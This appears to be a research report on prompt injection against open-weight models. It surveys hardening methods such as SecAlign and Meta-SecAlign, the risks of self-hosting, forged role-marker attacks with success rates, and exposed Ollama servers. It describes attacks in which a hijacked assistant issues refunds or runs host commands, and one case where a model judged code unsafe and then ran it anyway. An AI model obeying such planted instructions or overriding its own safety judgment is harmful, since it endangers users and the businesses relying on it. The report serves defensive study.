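| GPQA Diamond science questions | 83% | 83% |
| Chat responses preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 46% | 40% |

The human attackers were 127 paid workers, and those who succeeded against a target shared a bounty for it. They made 52 attempts per task against the trained model, up from 33 against the original, but succeeded about a third as often against the trained model. The perfect score on the internal injection test is less impressive because that test uses fixed attacks. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacker specifically against GPT-5-Mini-R, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily.

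### StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign

Another line of research deals with a narrower threat, in which the user is honest and any attack is in the data, as with the clerk and the ticket. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) traces the development of these methods. StruQ puts untrusted data in its own message type, separate from instructions. *SecAlign* (2024) then trains the model to respect that separation, using pairs of good and bad responses.

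Suppose the user asks for a recipe, and the data contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The good response, $y_w$, is an omelette recipe. The bad one, $y_l$, is about yoga. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method, adjusts the model to reduce

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[r(y_w)-r(y_l)]\bigr),\qquad r(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

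Here $r(y)$ measures how much more likely training has made a response $y$ to the whole input $x$, by comparing its probability under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with its probability under a frozen copy of the original, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. The loss falls as training makes the recipe more likely relative to the answer about yoga. OpenAI's rule makes an exception for planted instructions that are compatible with the user's, but under this rule the model should carry out none.

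When Chen and colleagues tried SecAlign on larger models and agent tasks, they found that it taught the model to ignore whatever instruction came last, because its training examples always put the planted instruction at the end of the data. In an agent with a long system prompt, the last instruction is often the user's request. On AgentDojo, a test of tool use, Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B completed 59.8 per cent of tasks before SecAlign training and 6.2 per cent after it. In one such failure, the user asked the model to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, and the model returned an empty message.

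Chen and colleagues made two changes. They put about half of the planted instructions at the start of the data, and they had the original model write its own good and bad responses to replace old ones from a different model. The resulting model, Meta-SecAlign-70B, completed 84.5 per cent of the AgentDojo tasks. It beat the original partly because it no longer got stuck in certain loops of tool calls, though the researchers could not determine why. Attacks in AgentDojo succeeded 1.9 per cent of the time, down from 14.7. No score on the other seven measures of usefulness fell by more than 2.7 points.

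Meta released the weights of this hardened model, the one that did poorly in Gray Swan's competition. Chen and colleagues' own tests help to explain why. Their attack used the model's weights to calculate which extra characters would make a planted instruction work, and it succeeded 47.1 per cent of the time, compared with 98.1 per cent for the original Llama. They call an attacker with that much access unrealistically strong. That is fair for a closed model, but anyone can download an open model's weights and run the calculation. An open-weight developer may therefore need more training to reach the same practical security as a closed-model developer.

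Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, combine the two approaches. These University of Zurich researchers trained the small Llama 3.1 8B on five ranks, from the platform's policy (0) to tool output (4). They changed DPO so that it demands a larger gap between good and bad responses when the violation is more serious. If rank $j$ tries to override rank $i$, the extra margin is

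$$\delta(i,j)=0.3\,(j-i)(4-i)$$

A tool result that overrides the builder's system prompt, as in the refund case, gets a margin of 2.7, while one that overrides only the user's message gets 0.3. The training set also has about 2,000 pairs with harmless lower-ranking instructions that the model should obey. The trained model followed the ranking more often than a model trained with ordinary DPO, and it refused harmless requests half as often.

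No published method comes close to solving the problem. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trained web-browsing agents against adaptive attacks, then tested them against attacks from Moonshot's Kimi K3. Training raised the share of tasks the agents completed under attack from 23.0 to 30.7 per cent. Even after training, one planted text per task lowered their completion rate by at least 47 percentage points compared with browsing without an attack.

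### What developers publish

DeepSeek's latest documents are mostly about capability. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares V4-Pro with open and closed rivals on 22 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding, long documents and agent work. Two of these, MCPAtlas and Toolathlon, measure how well a model uses tools, but none measures whether text from a tool can hijack it. The researchers also tested Chinese writing, web search and office work, and asked 85 colleagues whether V4-Pro was ready to be their main coding model. The official model card (DeepSeek, 2026) lists "general agent tasks" as an intended use and covers architecture, licensing and training data, but it has no section on safety or security.

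Z.ai published no agent security results for GLM-5.2 either, according to CAISI, although it called the model the strongest open-source one on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI's 31 public attacks still failed to hijack the model. Z.ai may have trained against injection without reporting it, or the resistance may be a by-product of other training. The lack of published results is therefore weak evidence that Z.ai or DeepSeek didn't train against injection.

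The broadest comparison of developers' priorities is Cisco's *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), which tested eight open-weight models and reviewed their developers' technical reports. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not acknowledge safety or security in their reports. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft described steps to make malicious fine-tuning less likely, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) published safety scores and admitted that some needed work. OpenAI also reported how often gpt-oss refused jailbreak attempts, and Cisco's results roughly agreed.

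Chang and colleagues connect these priorities to how well the models resisted attacks over long conversations. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 92.8 per cent of the time against Mistral Large 2, 87.0 against Llama 3.3 70B and 86.2 against Qwen3 32B. They succeeded 39.7 per cent of the time against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 25.9 against Google's Gemma 3 1B.

The pattern fits their account, but Chang and colleagues present the connection as an inference, and there are reasons to doubt it. Most of the tests were jailbreaks, which do not show whether a model obeys instructions in a stranger's ticket. The Gemma model had only one billion parameters and might have produced nothing harmful because it lost track of a long conversation. On single messages, it did worse than four of the other seven models. Cisco also sells AI security products and recommends them in the report. However, what the developers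 wrote and left out in 2025 is on record, and DeepSeek's V4 documents are much the same.

### Models without a separate system role

Some developers published prompt formats without a separate system role or advised against using a system prompt. Up to Gemma 3 in March 2025, Google's format for Gemma had only two roles, user and model, and Google told builders to put standing instructions in the first user message. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it advised users to avoid a system prompt and put all instructions in the user's message. A May 2025 update to R1 added support for system prompts.

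With either format, the shop's rules and the clerk's request would have had the same role, so a model couldn't learn from role markers that one outranks the other. Builders who followed the instructions exactly therefore lost one layer of the hierarchy before anyone attacked their systems.

Current versions accept system prompts. When McCauley and colleagues set system prompts against user messages, Gemma 4 31B nearly always followed the system prompt, so Google has clearly trained it to distinguish the two. DeepSeek's format is still sparse. According to DeepSeek's V4 notes, the system prompt comes directly after the sequence's opening token, with no marker of its own, and tool results go inside user messages, between a pair of tags.

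In the refund case, DeepSeek's format would therefore place the ticket in the same kind of message as the clerk's request, while OpenAI's format for gpt-oss would give the ticket a separate, lower role. V4 could still learn to treat text between the tags as data and to recognise the system prompt by its position. But the tags are not in DeepSeek's list of special tokens, so they are probably ordinary text that someone writing a ticket could also type.

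V4 does have a developer role, but DeepSeek reserves it for an internal search system, and its public service rejects messages that use it. This could surprise a builder who switches from gpt-oss, where the developer message holds the application's rules. vLLM is a popular program for running downloaded models, and its *deepseek v4 encoding* includes a routine that trims old reasoning from a conversation. The routine keeps system messages but deletes every developer message before the user's latest message, so rules in the developer role could disappear after the first exchange. According to DeepSeek's notes, the trimming switches off when the model has tools, so the refund assistant would keep its rules but a plain chatbot would not.

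These formats show that DeepSeek didn't design V4 around a ranking of roles. They don't show how V4 behaves.

### Cost and usefulness

Basic training against prompt injection is cheap. Training Meta-SecAlign-70B on 19,157 examples took seven hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost $560 at a high estimate of $10 per chip-hour. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, then trained more than ten specialist models and merged their skills into it. Its training system can run hundreds of thousands of simulated computing environments at once. A developer with those resources can afford some version of SecAlign.

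The $560 leaves out salaries, failed experiments and testing. V4-Pro also has more than twenty times as many parameters as Llama 3.3 70B. Chen and colleagues designed their method for models that answer without reasoning first, and they expect reasoning models to need reinforcement learning, which costs more. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs to train an attacker for hardening GPT-5.6. Z.ai, which had revenue of $105 million in 2025 according to CAISI, could hardly do the same. Cost therefore helps explain why smaller developers trail OpenAI, but it doesn't explain well why a developer would do nothing.

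Loss of usefulness was a better reason to skip this training in 2024 than it is now. A developer who tried the original SecAlign on an agent would have been right to abandon it, but Meta-SecAlign largely removed the loss, and not only for Llama. When Chen and colleagues applied it to Qwen3.6 27B, which Alibaba released in April 2026, the success rate of attacks in AgentDojo fell from 26.7 to 2.2 per cent, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 89.7 to 87.6 per cent. They tested Qwen with reasoning off, and later researchers broke the hardened version with attacks hidden in images. Still, outsiders greatly improved Qwen's resistance to ordinary text attacks using the finished weights, and Alibaba could have done the same before release.

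OpenAI's training still lowered GPT-5-Mini's scores by five points in chat comparisons with o1 and by six in user preference, and Guo and colleagues don't explain why. Developers who compete for first place in chat-quality rankings might well reject such training for that reason, though no published statement shows that any of them did.

### Competition on benchmarks

DeepSeek's 22 benchmarks and Z.ai's claim about coding show what these companies want people to compare. It is reasonable to infer that their training effort follows the same priorities, because a team that has to beat Kimi and GLM on a coding test next month won't score higher by training its model to ignore instructions in tickets. But this is an inference from what they publish, and closed developers compete on many of the same tests.

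Competition may also contribute more directly, by making models easier to override. Chen and colleagues compared three Llama models without special protection, and the one that followed instructions best was also the easiest to attack on every benchmark they kept. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to resist override, and their larger models are harder to override than their small ones. Three Llama models are too few to settle the matter, but their result makes sense, because training a model to follow instructions without teaching it whose instructions count will also make it better at following an attacker's.

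### Whose job is it?

Chang and colleagues conclude that Meta and Mistral leave much of the protection to whoever deploys the model. This is the only proposed explanation that appears in developers' own words. Meta wrote of Llama 3.3, as Chang and colleagues quote it, that developers who build on it are "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case". Mistral noted that Large 2 "does not have any moderation mechanisms".

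Leaving refusals to builders is defensible, because a hospital and a children's game need different rules about what a model may discuss, and a developer can't foresee every case. The argument is much less convincing for override, because nearly every builder wants the model to obey the system prompt over a stranger's email. A developer can provide for exceptions, such as a coding assistant that should follow the set-up steps in a project's files. Meta-SecAlign, for example, has an adjustable setting that blends the original and hardened weights, so each builder can choose how much resistance to keep.

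Leaving the work to builders is also inefficient, because a developer can harden a model once for everyone who downloads it. Otherwise, thousands of builders each have to find the method, rent the chips and check that the model still works, and a two-person firm will probably do none of this. Companies that host the model may not harden it either. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, the page for a hosted trial of the August 2026 version, describes the model as ready for commercial use and adds that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed it.

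### Reputation and products of one's own

Developers who only publish weights may worry less about attacks because the bad publicity would go to someone else's product, but this doesn't work well as a general explanation. It is plausible for the refund assistant, since customers would blame the shop and might never learn which model it used. But DeepSeek also runs a chatbot and a paid service, and the chatbot searches the web, so V4 processes strangers' text under DeepSeek's own name. Having a reputation at stake doesn't guarantee protection either, since Amazon's closed Nova models had poor results.

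How much a company trains against override may depend more on what its own product can do than on whether it has one. A hijacked search chatbot usually gives a bad answer, while a hijacked agent with access to email can send messages. OpenAI built its internal injection test around attacks like one it had demonstrated on ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser, which suggests that the product shaped the training. Public rankings might create similar pressure on companies without such products. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) proposes a minimum security standard for models and recommends hierarchy training, but a ranking will change little unless buyers consult it.

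### Open-weight developers that do invest

Google, OpenAI and Meta have released open-weight models that show signs of deliberate work against override. Google's Gemma 4 resists known attacks about as well as some leading closed models, OpenAI's gpt-oss uses a format built around ranked roles, and Meta published Meta-SecAlign with its training code. Meta had shipped Llama 3.3 without this protection and told builders to tailor safety themselves, but its research laboratory later worked with the University of California, Berkeley, to harden the model.

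Google and OpenAI already need research on resisting override for the closed models they sell, so applying it to an open-weight release probably costs them little extra. DeepSeek publishes its flagship and has no closed product to fund that research. This difference could explain much of the gap between developers, but GLM-5.2 is a reason not to treat it as a rule, since Z.ai publishes its flagship too.

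Much of the knowledge needed for this training is now free to copy. OpenAI released the IH-Challenge tasks and grading programs in March 2026, and any open-weight developer can train on them if it supplies its own attacker and computing power. Expertise may be harder to obtain than data. Chuan Guo, who helped lead the Meta-SecAlign work at Meta, has since moved to OpenAI and is the first author of *IH-Challenge*.

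## What protection is lost when a model is self-hosted?

A firm that self-hosts a model runs the downloaded weights on its own or rented machines. It loses everything the developer's hosted service adds around those weights, and it can also weaken the resistance the developer trained into them. How much this matters for override is less clear, because many hosted safeguards exist to stop account holders from misusing the model, whereas in the refund case the account holder is a victim of the attack.

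### One request, sent two ways

Suppose the two-person firm can either pay for the lab's hosted service or run the lab's weights on a rented server. Its software sends the same messages in both cases: the shop's rules, the clerk's request and the ticket with the planted instruction to refund £400.

The hosted service receives the request with a key that identifies the firm's account. It may check the account's limits, then run an input classifier (a smaller model trained to flag certain kinds of text) over the messages. It builds the token sequence and runs the model, and may then check the reply with an output classifier and log the exchange. On the rented server, the serving software only builds the token sequence and runs the model to produce a reply, unless the firm has added other steps.

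SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study of self-hosted servers carried out with the internet-scanning company Censys, lists content filtering, rate limits, usage monitoring and the ability to cut off abusers among the protections of hosted platforms. Services differ in what they offer, and most of these protections do more against misuse than against override:

| What a hosted service may add | Against an account holder's misuse | Against override by a ticket |
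|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Blocks requests for forbidden help | Helps if it also looks for planted instructions in tool output |
| Output classifier | Blocks harmful replies | Helps a little, but a £400 refund looks like ordinary work |
| Account controls and rate limits | Identify abusers and slow them down | Do almost nothing, as the ticket's author has no account |
| Logging | Preserves evidence | Helps to trace a hijacking afterwards |
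| Abuse detection | Finds suspicious accounts | Could reveal the same planted text in many firms' traffic |
| Central updates | Improve refusals for everyone at once | Can give everyone a more resistant model at once |

For the refund assistant, the most valuable protections are central updates and a classifier built to detect injections. Neither a hosted model nor a self-hosted one comes with a check on whether the jacket came back to the warehouse, so the firm has to write that itself either way. CAISI left the hosted safeguards on for closed models in its hijacking tests, so its comparisons with open-weight models partly measure the effect of those safeguards.

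### Wrong chat templates

A self-hosting firm also has to reproduce the chat template, the pattern of role markers the developer used in training. Ready-made serving programs usually handle this, but some software discards the roles before the prompt reaches the model. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) examines applications that use Handlebars, a tool for inserting text into templates. Microsoft's Semantic Kernel toolkit and some local serving programs turn a Handlebars template with several roles into one string and send it as a single user message. The shop's rules then have the same rank as the ticket. A hardened model such as Meta-SecAlign would probably also lose much of its advantage, because it was trained with untrusted data in a separate message type.

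Poor documentation has made mistakes in the chat template more likely. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) examined eight open models and found that only four had papers describing the template used in training. Adding one character to the end of the template defeated refusals in six of the eight models. *ChatBug* (2024) also got past refusals by departing from the trained format. Both studies tested jailbreaks on models that are now old. They show that trained behaviour can depend on the exact template, but there is little direct evidence that a wrong template makes prompt override more likely.

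### Role markers in untrusted text

The evidence is much stronger for forged role markers. An open-weight model's markers are public, so a ticket's author can type the same characters. The serving software's tokenizer then converts the text into tokens. Depending on the tokenizer, the model receives either the single reserved token that marks a real change of role or several ordinary tokens that spell out the same text, and the logs look identical in both cases.

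Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, measured how much this choice matters. They used 400 cases from InjecAgent, a test in which a tool's output contains an instruction to call a harmful tool, and added forged markers that made the instruction resemble a system message. An attack succeeded if the model called the attacker's tool:

| Model | Forged markers become reserved tokens | Forged markers become ordinary tokens | Role labels in plain words |
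|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% |

Spelling out a marker also makes the input longer, which could have affected the results. As a control, the researchers kept the reserved tokens and added the same number of extra tokens elsewhere. Success rates changed by less than two percentage points. On three of the four models, the reserved tokens accounted for most of the attack's success.

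Qwen3 was different because it could use reasoning to recognise the forged message from its text. With reasoning switched off, the attack success rate for markers spelled out in ordinary tokens fell from 75.3 to 35.8 per cent. Reasoning generally makes models harder to override, but here it helped the attacker. Removing the reserved tokens also lowered the attack success rate in AgentDojo's complete, multi-step tasks, by 10.3 percentage points for Qwen3 8B and 6.8 for Qwen3 32B.

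The serving program vLLM converts forged markers inside a tool result into reserved tokens. Hugging Face's software has an option that prevents this, but only for tokens that a model's configuration declares special. Many configurations don't declare the markers that surround tool output. Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face and found this gap in 33 of their 67 distinct tokenizer configurations, which cover 255 of the models. The firm could therefore switch on the option and still leave the part of the input that contains the ticket unprotected. An attack built only from these undeclared markers gained 9.4 to 19.9 points when they were converted into reserved tokens.

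Even a complete fix would not stop a persistent attacker. The researchers spelled out every reserved marker, then tried more than a hundred alternative spellings on each model. The most effective spelling came within 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points of the attack success rate without the defense.

Zhan and colleagues studied only self-hosted models, so their results don't show that hosted services handle forged markers better. But a developer that found the fault in its own hosted service could correct it for every customer, while each self-hosting firm has to find and correct it separately.

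### Compression

Compression, or quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 35 gigabytes at four, so firms with modest hardware have good reason to compress. Four-bit formats made up 72 per cent of the formats SentinelLABS observed on exposed servers.

Compression can change a model's answers in ways that average scores don't show. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites earlier work in which 5 to 13.6 per cent of answers switched between right and wrong while overall accuracy fell by less than 2 per cent. A shop that checked only average accuracy might miss a change in how the assistant handles one type of ticket.

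Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, compressed the small model Qwen3 4B in several ways and ran 300 prompts per test. In a four-bit version, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 14.7 to 19.0 per cent, a difference of 13 responses, which could be chance. Compliance with requests to deceive rose from 42.7 to 53.7 per cent, which is less likely to be chance. But a different compression method, AWQ, lowered compliance with unsafe requests to 11.0 per cent, and the four-bit version followed explicit instructions almost as well as the original. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) found that compressed models were often more robust to adversarial prompts when writing code.

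None of these results measures override. The closest evidence comes from CAISI's hijacking tests, in which a copy of GLM-5.2 with weights compressed to eight bits withstood every public attack. Eight-bit compression therefore doesn't necessarily destroy resistance. It isn't unique to self-hosting either, since Z.ai appeared to serve the same version to its own users, which is why CAISI chose it. CAISI confirmed that its copy reproduced Z.ai's scores on science and mathematics tests, but didn't compare hijacking rates with and without compression. It remains unclear how the more common four-bit formats affect resistance to override.

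### Further fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on one's own examples. The firm might fine-tune the assistant on the shop's old tickets to give it the right tone. This training changes the same weights that store the model's resistance to override, and ordinary tickets contain few examples of conflicting instructions that would help preserve it.

Fine-tuning can damage a model's refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.1 to refuse every harmful request in a test, then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples from a public collection. The model then complied with 67 per cent of the harmful requests. Using 5,000 examples raised this by only one percentage point. The researchers had trained the refusals themselves, and a developer's more extensive training might hold up better.

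*CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) also fine-tuned seven open models on cybersecurity material and scored their resistance to prompt injection from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure). All seven became much worse at resisting it. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.95 to 0.15, and the highest score after training was only 0.40. However, the 54,928 training records included malware, phishing campaigns and adversarial prompts, and each model was trained on them ten times. Ordinary fine-tuning data, such as support tickets, is very different, so the evidence that ordinary fine-tuning weakens resistance to override is also limited.

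Fine-tuning can weaken a hosted model's protections too. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) trained Google's closed Gemini 2.0 Flash on harmless coding tasks. In a test of harmful coding requests, the attack success rate then rose by 28 per cent and the model's refusal rate fell by 17 per cent.

### Corrected releases and old copies

If a developer makes its hosted model more resistant to prompt override, it can serve the new version at the same web address, and customers don't have to install anything. But publishing better weights doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded. For example, MiniMax's M2.5 resists override better than its M2.1, but a firm still running M2.1 doesn't benefit from the improvement.

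To benefit from a new version, the firm has to learn that it exists, download it, repeat any compression or fine-tuning, and check that the application still works. The developer often doesn't know who has copies of the model, and other people may have already compressed, retrained or renamed those copies, so the developer may be unable to warn the firm.

Automatic software updates don't solve this. Ollama, a popular program for running downloaded models, updates itself automatically on macOS and Windows, and Linux users update it by rerunning an installation script. Both procedures update only the program that runs the model, so they could correct a fault in that program but don't retrain the weights.

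SentinelLABS's scans of exposed servers suggest that old models stay in use for a long time. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, but Gemma 2 was consistently the third most common model family in the scan data, which run to December 2025. Some operators may have had good reasons to keep the older model, such as limited memory.

### Exposed Ollama servers

Self-hosting also makes the operator responsible for controlling who can reach the model. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and Censys found 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries reachable from the public internet. About 48 per cent advertised tool calling, and at least 201 had standard prompts that removed the model's safeguards.

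The total is cumulative, so it greatly overstates how many servers were online at once. The researchers saw 36 per cent of the hosts only once. About 23,000 appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for roughly three-quarters of all observations. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports 21,100 hosts on a single day that September. About half ran so many other services that Censys suspected they were honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. Of the remaining 10,600, about 1,500 answered at least one of two test prompts. SentinelLABS doesn't mention removing decoys from its count.

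The tool-calling label shows only that a model can write tool requests. A separate application has to carry them out, so some of these hosts may have had no tools connected, although SentinelLABS treats the tool-calling figure as a sign that these systems connect to outside software. The 201 unrestricted prompts are a misuse problem. If the owners chose them, the models were following their system prompts and nobody had overridden them.

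By default, an ordinary Ollama installation accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. Its documentation gives the default address as 127.0.0.1, and the operator has to change a setting to open it to a network. However, Ollama's instructions for Docker, which runs software in isolated packages called containers, give a command that publishes the model's port (its numbered network entrance) without restricting it to the local machine. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* warns that this is "insecure by default" and makes the port available to the outside world. A firewall may still block access, but someone who copies the command onto a rented server could expose a model without meaning to. Ollama requires no authentication for its local interface, so anyone who can reach it can use it.

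Neither SentinelLABS nor Censys attempted a prompt injection on the exposed servers, so their findings don't show that one would succeed. A stranger who reaches the firm's Ollama server can send their own system prompt, so they don't need to override the existing one. They can use the firm's computing power for spam or phishing, but they can't issue a refund through the model server alone, because the refund tool belongs to the firm's application. Closing the port to outsiders is necessary, but the malicious ticket could still hijack the assistant, because the application itself passes the ticket to the model.

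The risk is greater if the firm exposes the whole application. SentinelLABS describes a system connected to company documents that would reveal passwords or project plans to any stranger who asked. The stranger wouldn't need an injection either if the application doesn't check who is asking.

### What a capable operator gains

Self-hosting has security advantages. The shop's tickets contain names, addresses and complaints, which a hosted service would receive with every request. Ollama says it doesn't see prompts or data when people run models locally. A firm that rents its server still has to trust the server's owner, and a hijacked assistant could still send the data elsewhere if it had a tool for doing so. The operator can reduce the second risk by blocking the server's outgoing connections, with a narrow exception for the refund system.

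An operator that controls the tokenizer can run Zhan and colleagues' comparison on its own application and use the stricter encoder they provide. One that controls the weights can also use other defences, such as *CounterSteer* (2026), which adjusts a model's internal activity as it runs to suppress planted instructions. Without the adjustment, plain injections succeeded in about half of 52 test cases. In a follow-up test, an attacker who knew the exact adjustment and optimised against it apparently succeeded once in 52 cases, which the researchers attributed to a scoring error.

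An operator can also train the weights further. *SecPO* (2026) builds on the Meta-SecAlign method by generating, during training, attacks optimised to succeed. A single run on Llama 3.1 8B produces a hardened model and a set of attack examples that others can reuse to train larger models instead of generating new ones. Attackers can study public weights too, but they can't see changes that the operator keeps private.

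A bank with its own security team could use all of these methods. The two-person firm could block outgoing connections and test how its software handles forged markers, but it would probably struggle to retrain the model and check that it still processes refunds correctly.

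## Why do prototypes reach real users without safeguards?

A prototype can gain real users without anyone deciding to launch it. A builder shows it to one person, who finds it useful, and the builder adds another feature instead of stopping for a security review. Protections are usually missing because of several small decisions, most of which made sense for a demonstration.

### From a tutorial to the help desk

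Suppose the refund assistant began as a tutorial project on a founder's laptop, where it answered questions about invented orders. It needed no protection because the tickets and the money were imaginary.

The firm's first risky decision was to put the shop's refund rules only in the system prompt. This is common practice. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a large study of system prompts, calls them the main control mechanism available to product teams. Careful wording helps. *Beyond Jailbreak*, which assessed 199 popular LLM applications on four platforms, found that those with better-designed prompts tended to be more robust. But the researchers still judged 178 potentially open to misuse, such as being used for work far outside their purpose. Seventeen carried out malicious tasks without any adversarial rewording of the request.

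The firm may also have pasted the order system's password into the prompt because that was the quickest way to get the demonstration working. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that system prompts contain credentials "in many cases". Anyone who gets the model to repeat its prompt then has the password. Even large companies have failed to keep system prompts secret. In 2023, attackers extracted the full prompts of Bing Chat and Snapchat's My AI. Swept AI, a vendor involved in the study, says it has found live agents that reveal which tools they can call and demonstrate them after a single prompt.

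Next, the firm connected the prototype to the shop's real tickets and to a payment account. The account had full refund rights because a restricted one would have taken another week to arrange. From then on, a malicious ticket could cost the shop money.

An application built for one person on one laptop can do without logins or separate permissions until other people start sharing it. Gomez-Rangel, Vazquez and colleagues (2025), in *Rising Fast, Prone to Risk*, examined the documentation, configuration and code of 89 open-source LLM applications, each with more than 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers had designed all of them primarily for a single user on a personal device. Yet 37 also supported several users, and 22 used Docker packaging, which makes it easy to move an application to a cloud server. Fewer than a quarter of the 89 had any access control.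 Of the 20 that could run local models and had no access control, two supported multiple users.

One of the 89, ChuanhuChatGPT, stores chat histories in local files, so people sharing a server could find and read each other's conversations. Another, ChatGPT Web Share, came with a configuration template that contained the database username and password. Both faults show what happens when several people use software designed for one trusted user, though neither causes prompt override. The sample covers only popular projects, so it may not represent a two-person firm's first product.

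The last decision was to keep the assistant running once the clerk relied on it. The firm probably had some tests by then. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and found that quality checks were common but covered the agents' full workflows unevenly. A firm could check that the assistant writes polite replies and that the refund tool pays the right amount, but never test whether text in a ticket can make the assistant call the tool.

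### What builders know

Public code shows which protections are missing but not why. The builder may never have heard of prompt injection, or may have known about it and put off defending against it.

The most direct evidence comes from Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*. They interviewed 35 developers from different IBM product teams, all of whom were building agents for users. Each developer ranked five risks relevant to their product and explained the order. They then took one risk that their team had tried to reduce and mapped its causes, its consequences and the controls on both. The researchers coded the interviews by theme and counted how many developers raised each one:

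| Obstacle or reason for giving a risk lower priority | Developers, of 35 |
|---|---|
| Controls add engineering work | 22 |
| The risk belongs to another team or falls outside their job | 15 |
| They trust the model, tools or architecture | 14 |
| Mature controls don't exist | 13 |
| Controls make the agent less useful | 12 |
| Other business priorities compete | 10 |
| Time is short | 9 |
| Agents are too new for established guidance or expertise | 9 |

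The categories overlap and cover agent risks in general, not just prompt injection. A developer who didn't mention a reason may still have had it.

The developers in this group lacked guidance more than awareness of the risks. Ten mentioned attacks on the tools and data their agents could reach, and 14 mentioned leaks of confidential or personal information. One, whose agent handled bank transactions, wanted to protect "every step" from prompt injection. One developer described having "zero resources available", and another said that few senior colleagues had built agents and nobody was ready to take responsibility.

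Some IBM developers gave a risk lower priority because they trusted the system. One worried little about invented tool calls because the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models". That may be a fair view of accidental errors, but a model that rarely makes mistakes can still follow instructions in a malicious ticket. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* uses the term "model optimism" for the belief that better alignment or a stronger system prompt will secure an application. But eight of the IBM developers worried that agents would break the policies in their prompts, and one said that such constraints were "not really constraints".

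Some teams also lacked the time and money to add safeguards. One had limited engineering capacity and "prioritized other functionalities first". Others put off safeguards because their products or models changed faster than they could evaluate them. Lee and colleagues found that developers were more willing to act when a risk threatened the agent's performance, its adoption or a client's needs. One developer ranked exposure of personal data highly because clients always asked about it. If the shop never asks about malicious tickets, the two-person firm has less reason to spend a week guarding against them.

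Some teams and developers also left risks for others to handle. One developer's agent depended on another team's tool, which had a vulnerability. The tool's owners did not consider it a priority, so the developer's team had to look for workarounds. Another developer, who built the technical side of an agent, regarded any remaining unpredictability as "basically the organization's responsibility".

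These developers were probably better informed than most. Lee and colleagues recruited only people who had already worked on agent risks, and IBM had an AI ethics board and governance tools. There is little direct evidence about small firms and hobbyists, so the share of them who have never heard of prompt injection is unknown.

#### Two products that IBM researchers broke into

Interviews depend on what people choose to report. For *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues instead attacked two proprietary agent products in 2025, then asked the development teams what protection they had put in place beforehand.

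The first product, an assistant that found bugs in code and proposed fixes, ran on self-hosted open-source models. Anyone who could open an issue (a bug report) could hide instructions in it that were invisible on the normal web page but present in the raw text the assistant read. When a project owner tagged the issue for the assistant, the instructions took effect. The testers then ran commands on the host machine and reached storage that held copies of other customers' code.

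The team had considered security and restricted the assistant to an approved list of commands, but some of those commands could start other programs. The team also treated the owner's tag as consent to "any and all actions performed by the agent", although the owner couldn't see the hidden text. It relied on cloud infrastructure that had safely hosted ordinary applications, but the monitoring did not flag the attack because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

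This team knew about the threat but had trusted controls that didn't fit an agent. A warning about prompt injection would not have been enough, because the developers also needed to know why a familiar control would fail. Two products are a small sample, but they came from organisations with stricter coding standards and formal reviews, which a weekend prototype would not have.

### Inherited defaults

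Builders make some security decisions by accepting a default. The second product that Eykholt and colleagues tested was a platform for building chat agents from ready-made tools. Its developers treated it as a playground and imposed few restrictions, assuming that users would add safeguards before production. But users could also publish an agent to a public web address from the same platform without adding any.

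The testers could run arbitrary code on the platform's servers. In one test, the model identified the requested code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The platform did not restrict outgoing connections, and files from one session survived into others. Hou, Han and colleagues also blame insecure defaults and misconfiguration for exposing self-hosted model services to the internet.

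#### Model Context Protocol tools

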